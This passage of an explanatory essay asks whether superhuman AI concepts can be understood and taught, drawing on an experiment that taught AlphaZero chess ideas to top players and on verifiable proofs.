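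With only four players, however, some of the gain could be luck. In a set of twelve positions, one more correct answer raises the score by about eight percentage points. No comparison group studied unrelated positions, so practice with this type of puzzle may also explain part of the improvement. Players were scored only on their moves, and a player can pick the right move for the wrong reason. The experiment also did not measure whether the concepts helped the players in real games. But top players had already copied some of AlphaZero's habits, such as pushing a pawn up the edge of the board towards the enemy king.

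The second stage limits the conclusion more than the sample size does. Schut and colleagues discarded concepts that another network could not learn from examples, which eliminated most candidates. They showed that some of a superhuman player's ideas can probably be taught to the best human players, but the experiment could not show how much of AlphaZero's skill consists of such ideas. The rest may be a vast number of small judgments that nobody could teach quickly.

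### Human concepts and human rules

Claude had learned from human writing, and it had to build its Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from definitions that people could inspect. This makes it less surprising that Liu could base a written account on the existing literature. AlphaZero trained without human games, but it played by human rules on a 64-square board, and anyone can replay its moves. The evidence so far is therefore a fairly easy test of Hanson's optimism.

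A proof is also unusual in showing all its steps. If a superhuman adviser recommended a new tax system, no proof-checking program could verify the advice, and people might have to wait years to see whether it worked. This would be closer to the situation Vinge imagined in 1998, in which a mind has excellent hunches but cannot explain them.

His stronger claim, the comparison with goldfish, was about minds of a different kind. A proof or a chess move reveals very little about what such a mind would want, or whether people could understand why.
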